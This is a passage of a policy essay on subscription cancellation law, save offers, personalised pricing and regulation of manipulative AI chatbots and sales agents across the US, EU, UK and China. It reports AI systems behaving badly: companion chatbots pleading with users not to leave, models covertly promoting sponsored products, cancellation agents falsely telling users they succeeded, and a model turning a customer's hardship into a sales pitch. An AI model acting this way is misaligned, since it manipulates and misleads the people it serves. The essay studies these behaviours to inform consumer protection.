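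A new FTC rule could take a long time. The previous attempt took roughly five years from first notice to final rule, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. Dreyer and Slawe (2026) reported in *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* that the FTC had announced neither a replacement nor a timetable.

To call save offers unfair, the FTC would have to show that they cause substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment letter to FTC on Negative Option Rule* objected that the agency had considered only the harms of save offers and ignored benefits such as lower prices. Whether customers can avoid the injury depends mostly on how they can cancel. A discount next to a working cancel button harms hardly anyone because a customer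 can skip it with one click, but a half-hour phone call offering the same discount is much harder to avoid.

### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

Without the 2024 rule, the FTC can still use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. In June 2023 it sued Amazon under this law over Prime, the company's subscription for fast delivery and films.

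In its complaint against Amazon, the FTC said that people could join Prime with one or two clicks, but that canceling took at least six clicks across four pages with 15 options. Before they could cancel, members had to click through pages that reminded them of their benefits, offered them other prices, and let them turn off automatic renewal or stay. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The company simplified it in April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

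Members who only wanted to cancel Amazon Prime had to refuse several times, and could give up or get lost at each page. Each page might look harmless by itself, since some members would have wanted the cheaper plan and others might have forgotten a benefit they used. Business Insider reported in 2022 that Prime cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process in 2017. That figure doesn't distinguish members who were glad to find a better plan from members who never reached the last page.

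On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled for the FTC on part of the case, finding that Amazon had taken customers' billing details before telling them all the terms. The judge left a jury to decide whether cancelling was simple enough, but Amazon settled eight days later, soon after the trial opened. It agreed to pay a 1 billion dollar penalty and 1.5 billion dollars in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

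Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and let members cancel easily, through the same method they had used to join. An independent supervisor monitors the refunds. Members who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages and hardly used Prime automatically received up to $51. Others, including people who had tried to cancel and failed, could file a claim.

The size of the settlement gives other companies a strong reason to shorten their cancellation process. But because no jury decided the cancellation claim, the case doesn't establish how many offers a company can make before cancelling stops being simple.

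### What the states allow

California's older law required companies to let online customers cancel without steps that "obstruct or delay" them. According to the law firm Benesch, private plaintiffs and a group of California prosecutors argued that this wording banned discount offers altogether. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 settled the dispute in the companies' favour. According to the bill's summary on Vote Smart, offering a discount or another benefit, or telling customers what cancelling will do, does not unreasonably obstruct cancellation.

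The amendment requires a company that makes a counter-offer online to show a "click to cancel" button, or one with similar wording, next to the offer for as long as the offer is on the screen. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reads this as permitting one attempt to keep the customer. Before making a counter-offer by phone, the company must tell the customer that she can finish cancelling at any time.

The telephone condition may protect people less than the button does. A customer can press a button without explaining herself, but on the phone she has to interrupt someone, which will be hard for people who struggle to refuse a salesperson. An AI voice agent could give the required notice in its first sentence and then keep making suggestions for as long as she answers politely.

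New York State requires companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. New York City's rule, in force since 1 October 2026, does the same and gives more detail about which barriers are unreasonable. Companies may not hide the instructions, hang up on customers, fail to acknowledge a request or delay it unreasonably. *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) also lists misrepresenting the consequences of cancelling. An honest discount offer that a customer can skip is not one of these barriers, but making her refuse a series of offers one by one could be an unreasonable delay.

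The city can fine a company 525 dollars for a first violation and up to 3,500 dollars for a third or later one. It can also make the company refund whatever it charged after a customer's first attempt to cancel. If the film subscriber tried to cancel in January but was unlawfully obstructed until July, the refund for six monthly payments of 15 dollars would be 90 dollars. A company that obstructs thousands of people would owe refunds to all of them, which removes the profit from delay. The city's consumer agency, DCWP, cites an estimate in *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026) that the rule will save New Yorkers between 21.5 and 162.5 million dollars a year, a range so wide that the size of the effect remains uncertain.

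### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires companies to make cancelling a subscription straightforward, with no steps that aren't reasonably necessary. A compulsory page of offers would be hard to defend, since subscribers don't need to see offers to cancel. An optional offer next to the cancel button would be easier to justify. The act also gives subscribers a new 14-day cooling-off period when a free trial becomes a paid subscription or a contract renews for a year or more. The government planned to start these rules in spring 2026 but postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

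Since 19 June 2026, European Union member states have had to apply rules requiring an online withdrawal function. A company that sells through a website or app must provide a clearly labelled button for withdrawing from the contract and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period, usually 14 days. Customers fill in a short statement and press a second button to confirm it. The company must then send them an acknowledgement with the date and time, as evidence of whether they withdrew before the deadline.

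This button serves people who have just bought something, so it wouldn't help a subscriber who wants to leave after a year. It also wouldn't help the battery buyer, because she signed at her front door. Since July 2022, Germany has also required a separate button for cancelling most continuing contracts made online.

| Rule | What it means for a save offer |
|---|---|
| FTC proposal of 2023, dropped in 2024 | The seller needs the customer's consent first |
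| California, online | A cancel button must stay next to the offer |
| California, by phone | The seller must first say that the customer can finish cancelling at any time |
| New York State | The offer may not make leaving harder than joining |
| New York City | The same, with a list of banned obstructions |
| Britain, once in force | The customer must be able to leave without any unnecessary step |
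| EU withdrawal function | The customer can withdraw by button, but only in the first days |

### Notices before a renewal

These rules help only people who remember to cancel. Several laws therefore require companies to write to subscribers before charging them again.

| Place | What triggers the notice | When the company must send it |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Renewal | 15 to 45 days before the deadline to cancel |
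| Florida | Renewal | 30 to 60 days before the deadline |
| New York City | Renewal for six months or more, after a first paid term of at least a year | 15 to 45 days before the deadline |
| New York City | Price rise or other important change | 5 to 30 days before the change |
| New York City | First charge after a free trial of more than a month | 3 to 21 days before the deadline |
| Washington, DC | End of a free trial of a month or more | 1 to 7 days before the trial ends |

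Washington, DC, requires a company to send free-trial customers a reminder and get their agreement before charging them, so a trial ends if the customer does nothing. New York City's renewal notice doesn't cover month-to-month subscriptions such as the film subscriber's.

In 2023 the FTC proposed a yearly reminder for every subscription that doesn't involve physical goods. It reasoned that a monthly delivery of pet food reminds the customer that she is paying, while she may not notice a data security service at all. It withdrew this proposal in 2024 along with the one on save offers. The state attorneys general and Hoofnagle had also suggested a notice for people who haven't used a service for a long time, such as 24 months. Companies already have the usage data, and a notice such as "You haven't watched anything since March" would reach the people most likely to be paying for nothing, though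 24 months is a long time to wait before sending it.

### Who pays for the discount

A counter-offer can leave everyone better off, or it can raise the price for people who never ask to cancel. Suppose a service costs nothing to run and has 1,000 subscribers, some willing to pay up to 15 dollars a month and the rest only up to 9. Only people who find 15 dollars too expensive ask to cancel.

| | 700 would pay 15, 300 would pay 9 | 400 would pay 15, 600 would pay 9 |
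|---|---|---|
| Revenue if everyone is charged 15 | 10,500 dollars | 6,000 dollars |
| Revenue if everyone is charged 9 | 9,000 dollars | 9,000 dollars |
| Revenue from charging 15, with a save offer of 9 | 13,200 dollars | 11,400 dollars |

In the first case, a company that couldn't make save offers would charge 15 dollars and lose 300 subscribers. The save offer keeps those 300 and costs the others nothing. In the second case, the company would charge everyone 9 dollars if it had to choose one price. Save offers let it raise the price to 15 dollars, so 400 loyal customers pay 6 dollars more each month. The other 600 still pay 9 dollars, but they have to ask to cancel to get that price.

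Real customers also differ in how willing they are to ask. Some who can barely afford 15 dollars will never phone, perhaps because they dislike haggling or don't know that a discount exists. Citizens Advice, a British charity, estimated in 2018 that loyal customers in five markets, including broadband and home insurance, were overpaying by about £4 billion a year. Since January 2022, Britain's financial regulator has banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. But the rule doesn't require insurers to give everyone the discount they might give a customer who threatens to leave.

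Offering to pause a subscription is easier to defend than offering a discount. A subscriber who will be abroad for three months may want to stop paying but keep her settings, and letting her do so costs other customers nothing. But a pause can leave her paying for a service she has forgotten about, so the company should write to her before payments restart.

There is very little evidence on what happens after customers accept a counter-offer, and InfiniteWatch's figures don't show how long those customers stayed. The most useful period to study would be the months after a discount runs out, when people who accepted it just to get off the phone would probably try to cancel again. Companies have this information in their billing records.

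### Discounts set by the chance of leaving

Software can estimate how large a discount each departing customer needs to stay, so one may see an offer of 12 dollars and another an offer of 9. On 19 August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing, which it defines as using personal data to set prices by what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. The Commission approved the proposed statement 2–0 and took public comments into September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*.

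The FTC's proposed policy on personalized pricing seems to cover counter-offers to people who ask to cancel. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says it covers individual discounts, coupons and other incentives as well as prices. Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) adds that it includes prices based on inferences, such as how likely someone is to compare sellers, and a prediction that a customer will leave is much the same kind of inference.

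The FTC would treat secret personalised pricing as probably unfair or deceptive, but it isn't proposing a ban. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) points out that the FTC concedes Congress hasn't given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. Under its proposal, where customers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, the company should tell them that it does, on what basis, and which types of data it used. Tsoury reports that calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead people, while an accurate and complete statement that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay could be enough.

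A customer who expects to haggle doesn't necessarily expect software to have scored her viewing habits. This weakens a company's possible argument that nobody expects save offers to be the same for everyone, since many people know that threatening to leave can get them a discount. An honest disclosure to the film subscriber might read, "We based this discount on how likely we think you are to leave, judging by how often you watched last month." She would learn that the company expects to lose her, and might hold out for more. Some companies would probably prefer to give every departing customer the same discount, which would need no such explanation.

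Disclosure would do little for loyal customers. If the software rates a customer as certain to stay, she gets no offer and sees the ordinary price with no notice, so she can't object to a discount that she doesn't know other people received.

### Software that cancels for the customer

A customer who dreads the conversation could send software instead, as Rocket Money's customers can with Rowan. Software doesn't get tired or worry about being rude, so half an hour of offers wouldn't wear her down. She could also set her terms in advance, such as "Cancel unless they offer 9 dollars or less for at least six months." The company could still make offers, but she would hear only about those that met her terms.

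If everyone used such agents, the company could no longer tell from a request to cancel which customers were price-sensitive. In the second case above, all 1,000 subscribers would get the service for 9 dollars, which is what they would have paid without save offers. In the first case, the company would earn only 9,000 dollars by giving everyone the discount. It would earn more by ending save offers and charging 15 dollars, and the 300 subscribers who can't pay that would lose the service.

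If the agent's maker takes a share of the savings it negotiates, the maker earns money from a discount but perhaps nothing from a cancellation. That gives the agent an incentive to accept a discount, and a customer who wanted to leave could end up with a cheaper subscription that she still doesn't use.

Companies can keep agents out by banning automated access in their terms of use, insisting on a phone call from the account holder, or adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Hoofnagle wanted the FTC to prohibit such extra security for people who are cancelling. The agency refused to ban specific obstacles, partly because some have legitimate security purposes and partly because unscrupulous sellers would invent new ones.

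Companies can also go to court. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can shop for the user. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. The dispute is about shopping, but an agent that cancels a subscription also has to get into the customer's account.

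Some caution is reasonable when a software agent asks to cancel a customer's subscription. An impostor could cancel a stranger's phone line or insurance, and an agent with the customer's password can do much more than cancel. California's privacy law addresses a similar problem. It lets people authorise an agent to ask a company to delete their data, and the company may ask for proof of permission. Under a similar rule for subscriptions, a company could check that the customer had authorised the agent, but couldn't refuse the request just because software had sent it.

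## How laws on AI and manipulation apply

Subscription laws mostly regulate how easily a customer can cancel, while laws on manipulation regulate what the company tells her as she tries. Two examples show what the manipulation laws cover. In one, an adult says goodnight to a companion chatbot and it replies, "I exist solely for you, please don't leave." In the other, the battery buyer asks how to cancel, and the seller's AI agent reminds her that she spent an evening choosing the battery and has already cleared a wall for it. Neither message misstates a price or a deadline or physically stops anyone from leaving.

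### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits a short list of practices. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulation, an authority must establish every element in this table.

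| Element | The companion's plea | The reminder of effort |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since it works through guilt | Arguable, since it is true and human sellers use it too |
| Behaviour materially distorted because the person is much less able to make an informed decision | Doubtful for one reply | Doubtful if she can easily find the cancellation form |
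| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Staying a little longer | Keeping the contract |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Very unlikely from one reply | Depends on her finances and on what the battery is worth to her |

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies even if nobody meant to manipulate the user, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. This matters for companion apps, whose chatbots may have learned to discourage users from leaving without anyone telling them to.

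The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the ban as aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing. An open plea might not be covered under that description. But the act's preamble is broader and includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The father's open attempt to make Janice feel guilty about her trip to New York would fit the preamble better than the Forum's description.

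The reminder of effort is harder to classify. According to the AI Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with other laws. So whether the Act covers the reminder depends partly on whether consumer law already forbids it.

An authority also has to show that the message changed the buyer's decision, but it can't observe what the buyer would have done without the message. The company may have better evidence. If it tested the reminder on a random half of its hesitating customers, its own results would show roughly how many kept their contracts because of the reminder. The results wouldn't identify those customers, but the act also covers effects on a group of people.

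Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), authorities should consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. By contrast, a companion app is allowed to use human-like features to appeal to users and keep them engaged, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious unhealthy attachment or other harm. The guidelines are not binding (DLA Piper, 2025), but national authorities will probably follow them.

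A plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute falls far short of this threshold. Months of pleas might meet it if they drew a user away from friends or made an illness worse. The authority would then have to separate the effect of the pleas from the effect of the loneliness that led the person to the app.

The battery buyer's harm is easier to count, but it is less than the 6,000 dollars she paid, because she gets a battery. If the battery is worth 5,000 dollars to her, she loses 1,000, which may be significant for a pensioner on a small income but not for a surgeon.

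Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability. An authority doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the person was less able to make an informed decision, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Having second thoughts isn't on that list, and loneliness doesn't normally count by itself because the guidelines treat it as something anyone may experience. The provision would help a 14-year-old who got the companion's plea, or a buyer deep in debt whose difficulties the sales agent exploited, but only if they suffered significant harm or were likely to.

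Attempts to amend the act have focused on other problems. In comments that the Council of the European Union (2026) collected in March, Slovenia supported Spain's efforts to prohibit the generation of malicious content but warned against duplicating existing laws. Such a ban wouldn't cover either message. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots and customer service assistants otherwise face minimal obligations under the act.

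### Undue influence in European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits aggressive practices, whether or not they cause significant harm. A practice is aggressive if a trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice, and this leads or is likely to lead the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

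The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such pressure in a 2019 case about Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company whose couriers waited while customers read and signed their contracts. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, a courier told a customer that his employer might give him a bad assessment unless she signed. The companion's plea similarly makes the user responsible for what happens to the one who asks. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair also includes a similar tactic, telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy.

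The directive covers the plea only if the user is making a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay or use a contractual right. Ending a paid plan clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether saying goodnight does, although the Commission's guidance includes decisions to continue using a service.

Courts judge a practice such as the reminder of effort by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. That standard once made it difficult to argue from psychology, but in a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. A lawyer for the battery buyer could therefore rely on commitment bias, but would still have to show that the company held a position of power and applied pressure, and one true sentence about her evening probably isn't enough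 to show that.

She has a better case based on the surrounding conduct. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, courts consider its timing and persistence, and any onerous or disproportionate barrier the trader puts in the way of ending a contract. Persistent and unwanted messages are also on the list of practices that are always unfair. The agent might remind her of her effort, ask what worries her, answer that worry and ask again, without ever saying where to send the form. A court could treat the whole conversation as a barrier, even if every sentence in it were acceptable by itself.

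### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the rules on aggressive practices and adds new ones for digital services. It is not yet law. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and traders would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

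The proposed Digital Fairness Act would settle whether saying goodnight to a companion chatbot involves a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal's text confirms that continuing to use a service is such a decision. They also welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make a consumer vulnerable. The circumstance must still be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, so a recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary doubts about a battery would not.

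Article 10 would ban any online interface that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". Unlike the AI Act, it would not require significant harm, which would make it much easier to use. But the wording comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot's sentences are part of an "interface". A regulator could argue that the conversation is the interface, since the user has little else to interact with.

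The proposal also blacklists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, drawing on press reports of a leaked draft, lists ten practices, including making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and constantly pressing consumers to change a choice already made. The last describes a campaign to reverse cancellations. Five reminders of effort in two days could count as constant pressure, though a single one hardly would. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, citing a press report from before publication, mentions "nagging pop-ups" among the ten and adds that the Commission could extend the list without reopening the law.

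Users would also get a way to switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Commission's two recent proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. A switch that users have to find is weak protection if most people keep the setting they start with, as research on defaults suggests. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, likewise argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

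The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect consumers across the EU. It estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that this figure includes the value of lost time, which is mainly what a user loses because of the companion's plea. National governments could keep stricter rules on doorstep selling, so the battery buyer's protection would still depend on where she lives.

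### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, so the FTC would have to rely on its general power over deceptive and unfair practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices.

"I exist solely for you" is false if it comes from a chatbot that talks to thousands of other people. But nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and many would take the sentence as part of the fiction they came for. The FTC judges such claims by how an ordinary member of the intended audience would understand them, so it would have a better case if the company marketed the app to children or to people in distress.

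The reminder of effort is true, so the agent can deceive the buyer only by leaving something out. If she asks how to cancel and the agent answers with the cleared wall instead of the cancellation deadline, she may conclude that it is too late or that cancelling is complicated. The FTC can treat such an omission as deceptive.

To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to meet the same test as for save offers, which begins with substantial injury. Its 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough, which is a problem for a case about making users feel guilty. But a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so losing a minute of each user's time matters more on an app with ten million users.

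Avoidability is the main difficulty in both cases, because the user can close the app and the buyer can ignore the agent. The 1980 statement does give examples of sellers hindering free decisions, such as a repairer who takes an appliance apart and won't reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract, and sellers who promote fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Reminding someone of a wasted evening is much milder than either. A case based only on such a reminder would be unlikely to succeed, and the free-speech limits on restricting truthful advertising would make success even less likely.

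### Laws on companion chatbots

US states have moved faster than Congress. Twelve had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced that year. The early laws deal mostly with suicide and telling users they are not talking to a person.

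New York's law on AI companions has been in force since 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, they must also tell users that the companion isn't human. The law doesn't stop the chatbot from following that notice with a plea to stay. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

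California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, it requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and gives operators further duties towards users they know to be minors, including reminding them to take a break at least every three hours. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

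Some later bills directly address users who want to leave. Gluck and Fryc, who classify the provisions in state bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that some would bar a chatbot from urging users to stay or discouraging them from taking breaks. A Washington State Senate bill targets chatbots that simulate "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete an account. The original version prohibited this outright, while a later one required only "reasonable measures" to prevent it. In both versions, the provision follows a duty to keep sexual content away from minors, so it appears to protect only minors.

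Washington passed a companion chatbot law in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has provisions for adults as well as children, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). If the law, like the Senate's version, restricts appeals to guilt and abandonment only for minors, it will not protect an adult who says goodnight from a chatbot's plea to stay.

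Federal and European proposals are also aimed at children. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would stop chatbot companies from offering minors features designed to foster emotional dependence and compulsive use, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers of companions that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026). Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could say goodbye 200 times and count the guilt-tripping replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

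### China's duty to let users leave

The clearest rule on letting users leave an AI service comes from China, and it protects adults. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft required companies that offer emotional companionship to provide a convenient way to leave and not to obstruct users who wanted to do so. When a user asked to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. After two hours of continuous use, it had to show a reminder to take a break.

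A company might argue that "please don't leave" complies because a plea doesn't literally obstruct anyone. The duty to stop is harder to evade, because if "goodbye" counts as a keyword, a chatbot that answers it with an appeal has failed to stop. This duty also applies without any need to argue about guilt, intention or harm.

But a keyword rule could also cut off a user who types "goodbye" after saying they want to die. The draft separately required a human to take over when a user clearly mentioned suicide. It also prohibited using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. This ban might cover the reminder of effort if it came from a companion chatbot, but an ordinary sales agent probably falls outside the measures because it doesn't offer emotional interaction.

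| Rule | What it means for a plea to stay | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law | Allowed, with regular notices that the chatbot isn't human | All users |
| California's law | Allowed, with break reminders for minors | Mostly known minors |
| Washington's Senate bill | Companies must take reasonable measures against it | Apparently minors only |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Banned if likely to create emotional dependency | Minors |
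| China's draft measures | The service must stop when the user asks to leave | All users |

### The rules AI developers set for their own models

Some developers' published rules go further than most of these laws. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Its test for manipulation is whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them. The companion's plea fails this test badly. The reminder of effort also fails, because a sales agent could not comfortably add, "I mentioned the wall so that you would feel bad about cancelling."

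In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' real-world ties to its equivalent document, the Model Spec. The section is meant to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say these protections hold even when a business builds its own product on their models. Anthropic lets businesses restrict Claude's topics or give it another name and personality, but does not let them turn it against its users. Its constitution for Claude lists false urgency and exploiting emotions as examples of manipulation that a business may not order. OpenAI gave its section on real-world ties a level of authority that neither businesses nor users can override.

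The documents describe how the developer wants the model to behave, but the model may not always behave that way. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, leading models from several developers followed instructions to push sponsored books, and did so covertly when told to. Businesses are bound instead by the usage policy they accept to get access to the model. The developer can cut off a business that breaks the policy, but it may never find out about the breach, and it loses a customer if it acts. The battery buyer isn't a party to that agreement and would struggle to enforce it. A company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers can also retrain the model to plead as much as the company likes.

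### Whether general consumer law is enough

Technology companies argue that they already face enough rules. On the day the Digital Fairness Act appeared, the trade association CCIA published a statement, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), which also accuses the Commission of breaking a recent pledge to cut red tape. Groups in California have made similar complaints about a new chatbot bill, SB 1119. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the industry group TechNet is concerned that the bill overlaps with the state's existing companion chatbot law, and another group says it would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

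Relying on general rules has some merit. The European Commission's review found that the EU's existing consumer directives were still relevant and that their reliance on general principles suited a varied market. A general ban on undue influence also covers new tactics without the updates that a list of banned tactics needs. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of US state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. Ambrose, who works for the think tank ITIF, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

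ITIF (2026) also objects that no clinical evidence shows that so-called addictive features cause addiction, and that a rule against "excessive" use could apply to books and television. This is a fair criticism of the term, but it doesn't apply to every rule on leaving. For example, a ban on simulating abandonment when a user says goodbye doesn't depend on whether anyone is addicted.

Consumer groups reply that the general law is too old and too slow. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, says that central parts of the law are more than 20 years old and puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at 7.9 billion euros a year or more. It wants the law to stop assuming that the average consumer is rarely vulnerable online. In its review, the Commission also found gaps and legal uncertainty that significantly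 affect consumers and businesses, which supports part of BEUC's argument.

The strongest argument for a specific rule, such as a duty to stop persuading when asked, is that breaches are much easier to prove. Under the general law, an authority has to show that a particular message put enough pressure on an average consumer to change her decision. A company can rewrite that message overnight, or have a language model write a different one for every customer, and the authority then has to prove its case again for the new wording.

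Sales agents already test the industry's position, because the companion laws mostly don't cover them. California's and Washington's laws both exclude chatbots that companies use only for customer service. So when the battery company's agent brings up the cleared wall, an American buyer can rely only on the general law, which would probably allow the message.

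## Rules that could separate reminding from exploitation

The six rules proposed here cover things an inspector can check, such as the order of events, the number of messages and the position of a button, so an authority would mostly not have to prove how a message affected the buyer. Each rule has some precedent, but no country seems to have combined them.

1. A company carries out a stated decision first and makes any offer afterwards.
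2. A message may give facts, dates and reasons that the person has stated and still holds. It may not appeal to past effort or guilt, invent scarcity or withhold information the person needs.
3. The company may reply once. It must then stay silent for a set time unless the person writes again.
4. Leaving is as easy to reach as returning.
5. A company may not train or reward a system on reversals alone, and later regret must count against the system.
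6. An unsolicited sale with high stakes binds the buyer only once she has confirmed it away from the sales pitch.

### Carrying out the decision first

When the film subscriber asked to cancel, the company would end her subscription, send her a dated confirmation and only then offer her the service for 9 dollars. If she did nothing, her subscription would stay cancelled. The closest precedent is the British ban on letting gamblers reverse a withdrawal. Hoofnagle's "one-time 'no' rule" would have done something similar for subscriptions.

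When a customer sends software to cancel a subscription, the customer's instructions can affect whether it accepts an offer to stay. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) had 17 AI models try to cancel subscriptions on a simulated website that used shaming language, offered a discount and a pause, and added an exit survey. When the user had ruled out offers in advance, the models accepted none in 1,343 attempts. When the user had only asked to cancel, they accepted an offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts. Three of the models accounted for nearly all of those acceptances.

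Across both versions, agents failed to end the subscription in 440 attempts, and in 184 of these they told the user they had succeeded. The smallest model made 108 of the 184 false reports, and nine of the 17 models cancelled every time, so better agents may solve much of the problem. But a company that cancelled on request and sent the receipt straight to the customer would prevent both the failed cancellations and the false reports, whatever agent the customer used.

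Some cancellations are hard to undo, which is the rule's weak point. A subscriber could lose her saved files, and the battery buyer might have to pay more if she signed again. The company should therefore keep the data and the original terms available for a short time, such as 14 days or the rest of the withdrawal period. If someone writes something ambiguous, such as "I think I'm done with this", the company should ask once whether she wants to cancel now.

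### What the message may contain

ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, reports that people cancelling subscriptions encounter "emotionally loaded messages" as well as repeated confirmation screens. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would blacklist presenting refusal as the wrong choice. This is a partial precedent for the rule on content, which goes further by banning true statements about past effort.

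It is also the hardest of the six to apply, because a company can misuse a reason that the customer really holds. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who says money is extremely tight and must choose between a 150-dollar voucher and a 420-dollar refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended it "considering how tight things are right now". The customer had given that reason and still held it, but it was a reason to take the refund.

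A company should therefore be allowed to cite a reason only if that reason supports its option over the others open to the person. The battery buyer's wish to keep her mother's oxygen machine running meets this test if the battery can power the machine. Her lack of money would support buying a cheaper battery, but not keeping an expensive one.

The ban on withholding information also needs a limit, because no message can include everything. The rule could require a company to disclose what it knows about any use or worry the customer has mentioned. If the buyer has asked about heating, the assistant couldn't praise the free wiring without also saying that the battery is too small to run her heating.

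### One reply, then silence

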